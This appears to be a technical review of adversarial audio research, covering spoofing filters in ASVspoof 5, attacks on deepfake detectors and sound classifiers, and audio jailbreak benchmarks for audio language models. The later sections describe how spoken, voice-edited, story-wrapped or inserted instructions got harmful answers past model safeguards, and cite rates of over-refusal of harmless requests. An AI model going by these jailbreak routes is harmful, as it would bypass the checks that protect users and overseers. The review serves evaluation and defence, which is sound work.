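ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting fake voices, and the organisers release a new database with each edition. The fakes, called spoofed speech, come from text-to-speech systems and from voice conversion, which turns one person's recording into another person's voice. The fifth edition includes compressed audio. According to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), it is also the first edition to include adversarial attacks.

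Attackers in ASVspoof 5 start with a synthetic imitation of the victim's voice, whereas those in AdvSV perturb a genuine recording of an impostor. The ASVspoof 5 organisers used two filters to make the imitations more effective. Malafide helps them get past a fake-voice detector, and Malacopula helps them pass speaker verification as the victim.

Malafide is a convolutive filter, which makes each output sample a weighted sum of nearby input samples, as an equaliser does. The attacker chooses the weights to mislead the detector and does not have to compute new ones for each clip. *Malafide* (2023) describes fitting each filter to a particular fake-voice generator on one part of an earlier ASVspoof test set and testing it on clips from another part. An attacker could prepare such a filter in advance and apply it during a call.

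Malacopula adds non-linear processing, so it can distort the signal in ways that an equaliser cannot. Each filter is specific to one speaker and one generator. *Malacopula* (2024) fitted the filters with two verification models, CAM++ and ECAPA, and tested them on a third, ERes2Net, so its results measure transfer to a model not used in fitting.

Seven of the 16 attacks in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set use these filters:

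| Attack | Fake voice it starts from | Filter | Where the unfiltered fake appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A18 | A17, text-to-speech | Malafide | Evaluation set |
| A20 | A12, text-to-speech | Malafide | Development set |
| A23 | A09, text-to-speech | Malafide | Development set |
| A27 | A26, voice conversion with real background noise | Malacopula | Evaluation set |
| A30 | A18, itself a filtered version of A17 | Malafide and Malacopula | Evaluation set |
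| A31 | A22, text-to-speech | Malacopula | Evaluation set |
| A32 | A25, voice conversion | Malacopula | Evaluation set |

The last column matters for measuring a filter's effect. A17 and A18 use the same generator in the same part of the database, so a difference in detection between them is good evidence of Malafide's effect. The unfiltered fakes for A20 and A23 are in the development set, which has different speakers and lacks the compression applied to the evaluation data.

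The evaluation set for the detection task contains 138,688 bona fide recordings and 542,086 fakes. The challenge paper does not report how many fakes each attack produced. If all 16 attacks contributed equally, about 237,000 clips would have passed through a filter, but getting the exact number requires counting the labels of the individual files.

The filters make fakes more effective against speaker verification, though the size of the effect is less clear. The organisers' own system, an ECAPA model, had an equal error rate of about 5% against ordinary impostors and much higher rates against the fakes. A25 was the least effective attack, and its filtered version, A32, was more effective. The comparison is fair in that both use the same generator, but ECAPA was also one of the models used to develop the Malacopula filter, which may have favoured A32.

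The main detection results pool all the attacks. The two baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had equal error rates of 36.0% and 29.1%. The best entry trained only on the supplied data reached 8.6%, and the best entry that could use outside data reached 2.6%. The high baseline error rates can't be attributed to the filters alone. The training and development sets contain no filtered clips, but they also contain none of the evaluation set's other attacks, and the organisers suggest that noisier source recordings and better generators made the task harder.

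The pooled figures do set an upper limit on the miss rate for filtered clips, however. At an equal error rate of 2.6%, a detector misses 2.6% of all fakes. If filtered clips are seven sixteenths of the fakes, the detector misses at most about 6% of them, which would happen if every miss were a filtered clip. The same calculation for the AASIST baseline gives an upper limit of 67%, which is too high to be of much use.

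Commercial detectors have since done better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper about its own detector, cites a leaderboard on which four competitors have equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on this evaluation data. Under the same assumption about the share of filtered clips, the best of the four misses at most 0.9% of the filtered clips. The organisers had fixed the filters by 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how well one of these detectors would handle an attacker who fits a new filter to it.

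The organisers also tried to limit clues unrelated to fakery, which a detector could exploit in some earlier editions. In the longer database paper by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025), they describe reducing the differences between real and fake speech in peak loudness, overall length and the silence at either end.

The whole database is free to download and occupies 142.3 GB. The download page by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) gives a checksum for each file. For ethical reasons, the organisers withhold the protocols for generating the attacks, but researchers can request them by email. Outsiders can test any detector on the filtered clips, but need the organisers' help to make more under the same conditions.

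### A benchmark without attack files

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) compared far more attacks on fake-voice detectors than ASVspoof 5 contains. They trained 12 detectors, six that take the waveform and six that take a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. They then tested the detectors against eight attacks on five databases of fake speech, including ASVspoof 5. Four attacks were simple edits that shifted the pitch, smoothed the signal, added noise or reduced the number of amplitude levels. The other four used the detector's gradients, including projected gradient descent and an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

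The six waveform detectors had an average equal error rate of 30% before any attack. Projected gradient descent raised it to 87%, a rate at which a detector tends to score fakes as more genuine than real speech. Random noise, which requires no knowledge of the detector, raised it to 47%, the same as Carlini and Wagner's attack. On ASVspoof 5, the rate was already 43% before these attacks were applied, but that test set includes clips attacked with Malafide and Malacopula.

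The results for the six spectrogram detectors need an explanation before anyone relies on them. On ASVspoof 5, each detector has the same scores, to two decimal places, under all four gradient attacks, although the attacks are quite different. The scores printed for one detector, CQTNet, under projected gradient descent are the averages of the other five detectors' scores. These look like errors in preparing the table, and they affect the averages the paper reports for this group.

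Uddin and colleagues also retrained their four strongest detectors on attacked audio. After retraining, the two waveform detectors had an average equal error rate of 28% under attack, compared with 24% on unattacked audio before retraining.

The study describes a protocol but mentions no release of the attacked audio or code. The protocol lists the databases, detectors and settings, but many details are missing or unclear. The researchers list several strengths for each attack, but the main tables give one result without the strength that produced it. They measured sound quality only at mild settings, such as a limit of 0.001 for the simplest gradient attack, which they also ran at 0.2. They give the step size for projected gradient descent as 20, but the largest change they allow is 0.06, so 20 is presumably the number of steps. Anyone repeating the benchmark would have to guess the step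 size.

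## What counts as adversarial audio for sound classifiers and audio language models

Labels for everyday sounds are less clear-cut than transcripts or speakers' identities. Annotators choose the labels from a fixed list, and a street recording can contain several of the listed sounds. If a clip labelled "siren" also has a dog barking in the background, an attack that changes the output to "dog bark" makes the classifier miss the siren, but the new label still describes a sound in the clip.

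Wrong labels also differ in how much harm they do. UrbanSound8K, a public set of 8,732 short city recordings, has ten classes, including gunshot, dog bark, drilling and jackhammer. A security system that labels a gunshot as a dog bark may fail to raise an alarm, while labelling a drill as a jackhammer would rarely matter. The success rate of an untargeted attack counts both mistakes equally.

A faint change is also harder to define for a sound such as rain than for speech. Researchers can ask listeners which word they heard in a speech clip, as Alzantot and colleagues did, but a recording of rain has no words to ask about. Hiss that would be obvious behind a voice may be inaudible in rain or just make the rain sound heavier.

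The signal-to-noise ratio can also be misleading, especially for short, loud sounds. If a four-second clip contains a gunshot lasting a tenth of a second and is nearly silent otherwise, its average power is one fortieth of the power during the shot, or 16 dB lower. A steady perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB is therefore 34 dB below the shot, but it is the loudest sound in the other 3.9 seconds. In a recording of steady rain, a perturbation at the same ratio would stay 18 dB below the rain throughout.

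### Two studies that attacked clean recordings

*SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019), an early study, attacked three sound classifiers on each of three datasets: UrbanSound8K, AudioSet (632 classes of everyday sound) and ESC-50 (2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes). The attack was black-box, but it needed the classifier's confidence score for every class. It kept 25 candidate perturbations and repeatedly moved each one towards its own best version so far and the best in the group, until one produced the target label.

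The attack succeeded in 80% to 93% of attempts and took four to ten minutes per clip on average. In one example, a classifier labelled a gunshot as a dog bark at a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.55 dB. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so each probably comes from 150 attempts. The margin of error would then be four to six percentage points, large enough to account for the differences between the three classifiers on any one dataset.

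The perturbations were fairly loud. Du and colleagues cite a record-industry figure of at least 20 dB for imperceptible noise, and their average was below that in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset. They argue that the attack doesn't have to meet the figure as long as people still perceive the same sound, and they ran a user study to support this. Their standard is reasonable for an attacker who only wants to fool an alarm, but it is looser than requiring that nobody notice the noise.

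They also attacked two music genre classifiers, using GTZAN, a set of 1,000 half-minute excerpts in ten genres. The correct genre for an excerpt is partly a matter of opinion.

A much faster attack comes from Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*. They trained a neural network, the generator, to produce perturbations, so that each new clip needs no search of its own. The generator doesn't alter the waveform directly. It works inside a neural audio codec, a program that compresses sound into a much shorter series of numbers, called latents, and can turn them back into sound. The attack has three steps:

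1. The codec's encoder converts the clip into latents.
2. The generator adds a perturbation to the latents, chosen for the target label.
3. The codec's decoder turns the altered latents back into a recording.

Training the generator requires white-box access, because the gradient must pass from the victim classifier back through the decoder. After training, an attack on an UrbanSound8K clip takes about 4 milliseconds. The table gives targeted success rates on UrbanSound8K, TAU 2019 (ten-second recordings of urban places such as parks and stations) and Speech Commands.

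| Method | UrbanSound8K | TAU 2019 | Speech Commands | Time per UrbanSound8K clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 30.2% | 77.3% | 12.6% | 1.24 s |
| Carlini and Wagner | 92.2% | 96.7% | 66.2% | 6.14 s |
| FAPG, an earlier generator | 96.5% | 95.8% | 80.8% | 0.005 s |
| CGAN, another generator | 77.1% | 96.0% | 93.6% | 0.024 s |
| Codec latents | 97.2% | 94.1% | 77.7% | 0.004 s |

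The attack is faster than the older, search-based ones, but it beats FAPG on UrbanSound8K by less than one percentage point and about a millisecond, and FAPG had higher targeted rates on the other two datasets. Projected gradient descent may also look worse than it should, because Bhattacharya and colleagues set its step size equal to the whole permitted change, leaving little room for fine adjustment.

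The paper reports neither a signal-to-noise ratio nor a listening test, so we can't tell how audible the attacks are. The limit on the new attack applies to the latents, and there is no simple way to convert it into the limit of 0.01 per sample used for projected gradient descent. The paper also gives no result for clips that went through the codec without a perturbation, and compression alone might change some labels.

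The untargeted success rates, 99.1% on UrbanSound8K and 100% on TAU 2019, would include clips that the classifier already mislabelled, because any wrong label on an altered clip is a success under the paper's definition. The classifier mislabelled about 14% of the clean test clips in UrbanSound8K and 23% in TAU 2019.

The two studies share a dataset, but their results are not comparable because they used different classifiers and test clips, gave the attacker different access and put different limits on the perturbation. Both generated their adversarial clips from clean recordings. Bhattacharya and colleagues published their code, but running it without the same trained classifier and generator will produce different audio. Samizade and colleagues' dataset B is the closest of the stored collections described earlier, but its files contain spoken words, so testing a detector on them wouldn't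 show how well it would work on street noise.

### Four kinds of audio under one name

An audio language model takes a recording, often with typed text, and answers in words. Some transcribe the speech and pass the transcript to a text model. Others feed features of the sound directly into the language model, so tone of voice or background noise can affect the answer. Either type can process a harmful request correctly and then comply when it should have refused, which is a failure a classifier can't have. Researchers call an attempt to cause this failure a jailbreak.

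Papers use "adversarial audio" or "audio attack" for at least four things that can make a sound classifier or audio language model misbehave. Only one clearly fits the definition at the start of this report, in which a small change δ is added to a recording x and the result, x′ = x + δ, still sounds harmless.

**An optimised perturbation** counts as adversarial audio whether it makes the model give a wrong answer or a forbidden one. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) classify attacks on audio language models in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, and they put such perturbations in a separate category from ordinary audio edits such as reverberation or compression.

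**A harmful request spoken aloud** is not adversarial audio, because there is no original recording and no perturbation, and any listener can hear what the speaker wants. If the model complies, it has recognised the words correctly, and the fault is that it did not refuse. Even the formal definition of a jailbreak in the survey by Wen and colleagues would exclude such a request, because the definition requires the attack recording to stay within a distance ε of an original.

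**A request with a changed accent, emotion or background** is harder to classify. Subtracting the original x from the edited version gives a perturbation δ, but its size means little. If an attacker doubles the volume of a recording, δ equals x and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0 dB, as if noise as loud as the speech had been added. A listener still hears the same sentence, only louder. A new accent also changes nearly every sample, while the words stay the same.

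One solution is to limit the change in meaning instead of the change in the waveform. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) require S(x, x′) ≥ τ, where S measures how similar in meaning the edited recording x′ is to the original x, and τ is a threshold. To set the limits for each type of edit, they transcribed edited clips, compared the transcripts with the original request and had people check the results. The rule does not restrict how audible an edit can be.

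How the attacker chose the edit also matters. Adding the same crowd noise to every request is an ordinary robustness test, but trying dozens of edits on one request and keeping whichever gets an answer is a search against the model. This is much like Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, except that the change doesn't have to be faint.

**Misleading speech inserted into a conversation** literally satisfies the equation, since the attacker adds one sound to another. But the added sound is intelligible speech, and the model's mistake is to follow instructions from the wrong source. Feng and colleagues describe 2026 work by Ivry and Watanabe in which malicious instructions placed partway through a harmless conversation got past the initial safety filters. Such an attack would be an adversarial example in the original sense only if the inserted speech were too faint for people to notice.

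### Everyday sentences with noise and changed emotion

For the Chat-Audio Attacks benchmark, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, took 360 sentences from television dialogue and Common Voice and had a synthetic voice read them clearly. They then made altered versions with different words, the opposite emotion, clashing background music, audible noise, or tones at 15 Hz and 22,000 Hz, which humans can't hear. The benchmark contains no harmful requests.

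The paper counts 1,680 adversarial samples, but 360 are the unaltered readings, which leaves 1,320. None of the samples contains an optimised perturbation. In the clips with changed words, the voice might say "recommendations" instead of "suggestions", which few people would call an attack. Wen and colleagues list the benchmark among adversarial attacks, but their own definition requires that people be unable to tell the altered audio from the original.

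Yang and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o rate the coherence of all the answers from 1 to 5. They conclude that GPT-4o was the most resilient. It started highest, at 4.45, but fell to 2.57 with natural noise such as wind and thunder, while LLaMA-Omni, an open model, fell from 3.50 to 2.72. In ratings by five students, GPT-4o also lost more than any other model when the clips contained the supposedly inaudible tones, falling from 4.33 to 3.08.

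Anyone using the 22,000 Hz clips should check the clips' sampling rate first, because a digital recording can only hold a tone of that frequency if it has more than 44,000 samples a second. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech models, the same formula produces a 6,000 Hz tone that most people can hear.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the word error rate between each model's answers to the clean and the altered audio. This is a poor measure for conversation, because two good answers can share few words. When the voice had the opposite emotion, GPT-4o's word error rate was 107%, but the average coherence of its answers fell only from 4.45 to 4.35.

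### Harmful requests read by a synthetic voice

Song and colleagues began their benchmark, AJailBench, with 1,495 written jailbreak prompts. They kept only prompts that had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, then turned them into speech using 118 synthetic voices with British, American, Australian and Indian accents. This base set contains unperturbed spoken requests.

They also ran the written prompts on the text models behind some of the audio models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the request from the effect of sound. Speaking the prompts gave the attacker no advantage on three of the four models. GPT-4o gave no standard refusal to 19.0% of the spoken prompts and 31.7% of the written ones, and Gemini and Qwen2-Audio also gave standard refusals more often to speech than to text. LLaMA-Omni gave no standard refusal to 85.2% of the spoken prompts and 67.7%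 of the written ones.

The success rate here is crude because it counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "Sorry, I can't". Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer violated a content policy, and the two measures differ widely. For SALMONN, an open audio model, the success rate was 13.7%, but GPT-4o found violations in 57.7% of answers. Unless GPT-4o was wrong, many of those answers must have contained both a refusal phrase and forbidden content.

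JALMBench takes a similar approach. According to Feng and colleagues, it combines requests from existing text benchmarks, applies known written jailbreak methods to them and converts the results to speech.

### Harmful requests with altered sound

For *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,700 harmful requests, had a synthetic voice read them and made 20 edited versions of each. The edits change the speed, pitch, intonation or emphasis, add noise, or imitate an emotion or a celebrity's accent. The main set has 4,700 unedited clips and 94,000 edited ones. The paper gives a total of 157,782 clips, including extra sets for a stronger attack and a defence, but the rows of its table add up to 159,783.

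Cheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer was longer than 50 words and an automatic safety classifier judged it harmful. The effect of an edit depended heavily on the model. On the more explicit requests, the larger version of SALMONN gave harmful answers to 31.3% of the unedited clips. Adding machine noise raised this to 59.9%, and playing the speech at 1.5 times normal speed lowered it to 8.4%. For Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 edits lowered the rate. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer, since it may have failed to recognise the request.

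The stronger attack tried 32 combinations of edits on each of 262 requests and succeeded on a request if any combination worked. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% for the smaller SALMONN and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio. Part of the increase may come from having more attempts. If GPT-4o-Audio had an independent 0.7% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for about 20% of requests. The attempts aren't independent, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. A fair control would put each unedited request to the model 32 times.

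Song and colleagues searched for edits more systematically. In the second part of AJailBench, an optimisation program chose among seven types of edit, including changes of speed, fades and natural noise, to make each model's answer as unlike a standard refusal as possible. They conclude that even subtle edits weaken the models' safety. Their results are less clear than that:

| Model | No standard refusal: base → edited | Policy violation: base → edited |
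|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% |
| Gemini | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% |

After the edits, every model refused less often but also violated the policy less often, and the answers became less relevant to the requests. Most likely, the models misinterpreted some of the edited speech and gave harmless, irrelevant answers, which count as successes because they contain no refusal phrase. The search made such answers more likely because its only goal was to avoid refusals.

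The base rates in this comparison also differ from those in the paper's main results. SALMONN's is 35.6% in this comparison and 13.7% in the main results, a difference nearly three times the effect of the edits.

Feng and colleagues made a more consistent comparison in 2026, testing ten open models on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. With no attack, the models gave unsafe answers to 7.1% of the harmful requests. Wrapping the request in a fictional story raised this to 37.6%. Trying each request in a range of voices, accents, emotions and languages, and counting it if any version succeeded, raised the rate to 45.8%, the highest in the study. The story was tried only once per request, so it may well be the more effective method. Some of the spoken versions were also translations, which change the words as well as the sound.

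The harmless requests are useful because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on the other benchmarks. Even without a defence, the ten models refused 17.1% of them. A protective instruction cut the average success rate of the attacks from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 46.1%. A separate guard model blocked almost all attacks that stated the harmful instruction outright, but barely affected the search over voices, which still succeeded 44.1% of the time. None of the five attacks in the comparison used an optimised perturbation.

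The table shows what each benchmark can test. All three papers describe public releases.

| Benchmark | Released by | Starting material | Altered clips | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-Audio Attacks | Yang and colleagues | 360 everyday sentences | 1,320 | A worse or different answer |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench, main set | Cheng and colleagues | 4,700 harmful requests | 94,000 | A harmful answer of more than 50 words |
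| AJailBench, base set | Song and colleagues | 1,495 written jailbreaks | None; 1,495 spoken prompts | No standard refusal, or a policy violation |

### Perturbations against models that also process video

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also uses optimised perturbations, this time against models that combine sound, video and text. It alters the soundtrack but not the video or the written question. The attack is white-box, untargeted and universal, and it limits how much any sample can change.

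They compared six training objectives on VideoLLaMA2, an open model. One lowered the probability of the correct answer. Another targeted the audio encoder, which turns sound into features for the rest of the model, and pushed the altered sound's features away from the original's. Three interfered with attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the answer. The last disrupted the model's internal states.

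Attacking the encoder was by far the strongest single objective. On AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, it changed 89.1% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. Lowering the probability of the correct answer changed only 10.3%. All six objectives together changed 96.0%. Hussain and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the attack.

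The perturbation was much less effective on other datasets. On Music-AVQA, which has questions about musical performances, the combined attack changed only 13.8% of correct answers. The encoder attack changed 12.9%, but this rose to 89.1% when Hussain and colleagues trained it on Music-AVQA instead. The encoder attack therefore seems to exploit something about the clips or questions in its training set as well as a weakness in the encoder. The perturbation also had limited effect on other models.

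On AVSD, where the model writes a summary and another language model judges it, all six objectives had success rates between 41% and 57%. Some of this apparent success may be ordinary variation in the summaries or the judging, since even objectives that had little effect on the other datasets fell in this range.

Hussain and colleagues report that attacks can succeed with low perceptual distortion, which they describe partly as a signal-to-noise ratio above 0 dB. That requirement is much weaker than Olivier and Raj's rule of thumb for imperceptible noise, which is 30 to 40 dB. The other measure, LPIPS, comes from image research, and they apply it to spectrograms. In a separate test on Whisper, the success rate depended mainly on the size of the perturbation and passed 97% only when the distortion was severe.

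## What it means to verify an entry

A stored attack is verified if someone has checked that the file produces the stated wrong output on a named model under stated conditions. Running the attack code and saving the output is not enough. An entry can fail because of a problem with the original clip, the file format, the software, the listener or the documentation.

### The original clip

The model has to handle the unaltered recording correctly, or the error may have nothing to do with the perturbation. The keyword spotter that Alzantot and colleagues attacked is right about 90% of the time, so it would mislabel around 50 of 500 randomly chosen unaltered clips. If it already labels a clean "off" as "up", an attack aimed at "up" succeeds with no perturbation.

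A recogniser can get some words in a sentence right and others wrong, even without an attack. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 12.4% on clean LibriSpeech clips and 27.5% on clean Common Voice clips. Requiring perfect transcripts would rule out many ordinary recordings, so an entry for an untargeted attack should give the recogniser's transcripts of both the clean and the attacked clip. This is less of a problem for targeted attacks, because a recogniser is very unlikely to mistake ordinary speech for "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

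An attack on speaker verification counts only if the model rejects the impostor's original clip. Wang and colleagues make this condition part of their definition of an attack, but AdvSV 2.0 seems to include all 5,669 impostor clips. ECAPA's equal error rate on this speech is 1.15%, so if the threshold is set at that point, the model would accept about 65 of the clips without an attack. Those clips would still look like successful attacks, because the attack procedure alters a clip once before it compares the score with the threshold.

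### What saving a file does to a perturbation

The stored file must also produce the wrong output. Attack code usually works with fractional numbers in memory, while most audio files store whole numbers. Carlini (2018) explains in slides on the DeepSpeech attack that the examples survive rounding to 16-bit integers only if the attacker adds some random noise during the search. Researchers who measure success before saving the audio could publish files that don't work.

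The AdvSV 2.0 limit of 0.01 of full scale is about 328 steps in a 16-bit file (0.01 × 32,768). Rounding moves a sample by at most half a step, so it barely affects a perturbation of that size.

Much fainter perturbations can disappear. If the original sample is 1,200 and the attacker adds 0.4, the file stores 1,200 again. A perturbation that stays below half a step (0.000015 of full scale) everywhere leaves the file identical to the original. For speech with a typical sample value of 3,000, this limit corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 76 dB, which makes the perturbation far fainter than the attacks in these collections. For a very quiet recording with a typical value of 50, the ratio is only 40 dB.

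Carlini's perturbations were much larger than half a step, so size can't be why they needed the extra noise. The search tends to stop when the model has only just switched to the wrong output, and a very small disturbance can then switch it back. Even a large perturbation may therefore fail in the saved file, so someone has to run the file to check that it works.

Clipping affects loud recordings. A 16-bit file can't hold a sample value above 32,767, so if a sample is at 32,700 and the attacker adds 328, clipping removes 261 of the 328 steps. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by restricting the search to values that the file can hold.

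Coarser rounding weakens the attacks far more. The temporal-dependency study rounded every sample to the nearest multiple of 256, which leaves about as many levels as 8-bit audio. The success rate of attacks on a keyword spotter, with perturbations of at most five steps, fell from 84% to 2.1%, and 64% of the attacked clips got their correct label back. The success rate of CommanderSong, which hides commands in music, fell from 100% to 4%, or one file out of 25.

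Attackers can prepare for rounding by building it into the search. When the same researchers did this, 98% of the attacks on LibriSpeech clips and all of those on Common Voice clips still worked after rounding. However, the perturbation was much louder, peaking 11 dB below the LibriSpeech speech instead of 36 dB below. Rounding was also generally ineffective in *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which uses adversarial audio in spoken CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated programs. Even steps of 1,024 did not substantially lower the recogniser's word error rate. Those clips only have to prevent a correct transcript, so they can tolerate more damage than attacks that must produce an exact phrase.

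Resampling can ruin a file too. Halving the rate from 16,000 to 8,000 samples a second removes everything above 4,000 Hz, and converting back does not restore it. In the temporal-dependency study, this round trip cut the keyword attack's success rate to 3.2% and left two of the 25 CommanderSong files working. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses rounding and resampling deliberately, as defences. A download script that converts files to another format may accidentally do the same.

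Even a mild filter can weaken an attack. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) tested a genetic attack by Taori and colleagues that puts its noise between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where human hearing is less sensitive. The attack reduced a speaker-identification model's accuracy to 31.3%, but removing everything above 7,000 Hz brought it back up to 79.3%. Zeng and colleagues used the Taori method for their 600 black-box files, so some of those may be equally fragile, although DeepSpeech may not react in the same way as a speaker-identification model.

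The safest practice is to save the adversarial audio in a lossless format at the target model's sampling rate, read it back from disk, and record the model's output on the reloaded file.

### The software, and whether the result repeats

An entry has to name the version of the victim model, because a file that works on one version can fail on the next, as Zeng and colleagues' "sore eyes" file did. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) attacked another version of DeepSpeech, 0.4.1.

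The decoder can differ even when the model is the same. Olivier and Raj ran Whisper through OpenAI's own code, with a beam search that keeps five candidate sentences. The sample code on Olivier's dataset card loads Whisper through a different library and sets no beam size, which in that library normally means greedy decoding. Anyone who follows the card is probably checking the files under different conditions from those used for the published success rates. The files may still work, but if one fails, it would be hard to tell whether the file or the change in conditions is responsible.

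An entry should also record the attack's settings, not just its name. Olivier and Raj found that Carlini and Wagner's method had trouble with Whisper because the first piece of the target text was unusually hard to force, so they gave it double weight. They also changed the penalty on loud perturbations, using 0.25 for the two smallest model sizes and 1 for the others. If an entry records only "Carlini and Wagner", a user might attribute a difference in loudness to the models when part of it comes from the settings. Carlini and Wagner warn in the instructions for their code that it is not the code they used in the paper, so anyone who ran it should record which version they had.

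A fixed recogniser will normally give the same transcript for the same file every time, but playing the file through a loudspeaker adds new noise on each attempt. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports that files needed much less perturbation to work half the time than to work every time. One successful playback can't show whether a file works every time or only half the time. Even ten playbacks leave a lot of doubt. Protopopov's four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. An entry should give the number of attempts as well as successes.

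### A recipe that did not reproduce

Zeng and colleagues tried a two-stage method from the CommanderSong paper, attacking Kaldi first and then DeepSpeech. The paper describes this as a way to make one file that fools both systems, but the files they made fooled only DeepSpeech. They also chained two attacks, on DeepSpeech versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1, and none of those files fooled both versions.

The likely reason is that the second stage uses only DeepSpeech's output, so nothing preserves the effect on Kaldi, for which the new perturbation is just noise. The CommanderSong researchers' own files may still have worked. Changing one Kaldi setting was enough to stop CommanderSong files from working, so a difference in set-up might explain the conflicting results. But the attempt shows that a check after the first stage is weak evidence about the finished file, so if an entry claims two victims,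 the final version has to be tested on both.

### Whether people still hear the original

Listening tests can measure different things. Alzantot and colleagues asked people which word they heard. A clip with an obvious hiss can pass that test, because people can still recognise a "yes" through the noise. A stricter test would measure whether people can tell the attack from the original.

Travers and colleagues think nobody can verify imperceptibility in general, because it depends on the listener, the equipment, the volume and the background noise. They argue that an attacker only needs audio that could plausibly be genuine. To test this for speaker identification, they recruited workers online, played them six training clips with the expected answers, then had them rate 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. Excluding people who failed the attention checks left 119 listeners from 150 submissions.

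The listeners rated Devil's Whisper, a successor to CommanderSong that also hides commands in songs, as abnormal 93.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because a song is out of place in an identity check. They also rated noisy genuine clips as abnormal 46.2% of the time and randomly chosen genuine clips 30.0% of the time. Without these baselines, a 40% rating for an attack would look like a failed disguise, though the attack might sound no worse than an ordinary bad recording.

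Travers and colleagues chose clean-sounding originals for the attacks and removed some weak attack files that had failed to fool the model, so their study doesn't check whole collections. Both choices are reasonable for comparing attack methods, but a collection without this selection might sound worse.

Many researchers rely on a loudness limit instead of listeners. Olivier and Raj say they count a targeted attack as successful only if its signal-to-noise ratio is above 30 dB. Yet the successful attacks on the medium and large multilingual models average 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so Olivier and Raj can't have applied the rule consistently.

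In AdvSV 2.0, Wang and colleagues assume that people won't notice a perturbation within the limit of 0.01. That depends on how much of the limit the attack uses, so the signal-to-noise ratio has to be calculated for each file. Against a single model, the attack takes at most 20 steps of 0.0005, so a sample reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. For speech with a typical sample value of 3,000, stopping after one step gives a ratio of about 45 dB, and few people would notice the perturbation. If every sample reached the limit, the ratio would be 19 dB, and many people probably would notice it.

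### Which collections include failures

A filtered collection contains only attacks that worked. The Zeng collection is the clearest example, since every attack file in it was checked against the system it targets.

The Whisper collection appears to be unfiltered. Olivier writes on the card that the targeted files fool Whisper "when successful", which suggests that some don't. In the paper, Olivier and Raj attacked 17 clips for each of nine Whisper models, and the success rate ranged from 52.9% (nine clips) for the small multilingual model to 100% for the English-only base model. Across the nine models, 121 attacks succeeded and 32 failed. They say they released all their adversarial examples, so about a fifth of the targeted files probably don't produce the target phrase.

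AdvSV 2.0 contains 45,352 attack files that were not played through a loudspeaker. That is exactly 5,669 × 8, so none seem to be missing. The count alone doesn't show whether failed attacks were meant to be removed, because all of these attacks worked on the surrogate models used to create them and a filter would have had nothing to remove.

The replayed files are more informative. The ordinary attacks again form a complete set, but only 33.5% of the replayed RawNet attacks still fool RawNet. About 34,000 of the 51,021 recordings in that group therefore do not fool the model they targeted. This is an inference from the counts and success rates, but no other explanation seems to fit them.

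The Samizade archives are harder to judge. Dataset B includes all nine attacks on every recording, but the genetic search used to make it failed in 13% of Alzantot and colleagues' attempts. At that rate, and if the failures were independent, all nine attacks would work on only about 29% of recordings, so Samizade and colleagues would have had to try around 70 recordings per word to get 20 on which every attack worked. They may have done that, or used settings that failed less often. If not, some of the 1,800 files are failed attacks.

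### How the choice changes a detector's score

Suppose a collection has 1,000 attack files, of which 800 fool the victim model and 200 don't. Detector A, like Zeng and colleagues' detector, compares transcripts from several recognisers, while Detector B checks the waveform for traces of a perturbation.

| Detector | Flagged, of 800 successes | Flagged, of 200 failures | Score on successes only | Score on all files |
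|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, compares transcripts | 760 | 80 | 95% | 84% |
| B, analyses the waveform | 720 | 180 | 90% | 90% |

Detector A scores higher on the filtered set, and detector B scores higher on the unfiltered one. A misses most of the failed attacks because the victim still transcribes many of them correctly, so the recognisers' transcripts match. Those misses would do no harm in practice, so 95% is the fairer score for A if the goal is to stop successful attacks. Failed attacks also matter to someone who wants to know that an attack is under way, perhaps to block the sender before a better attempt arrives.

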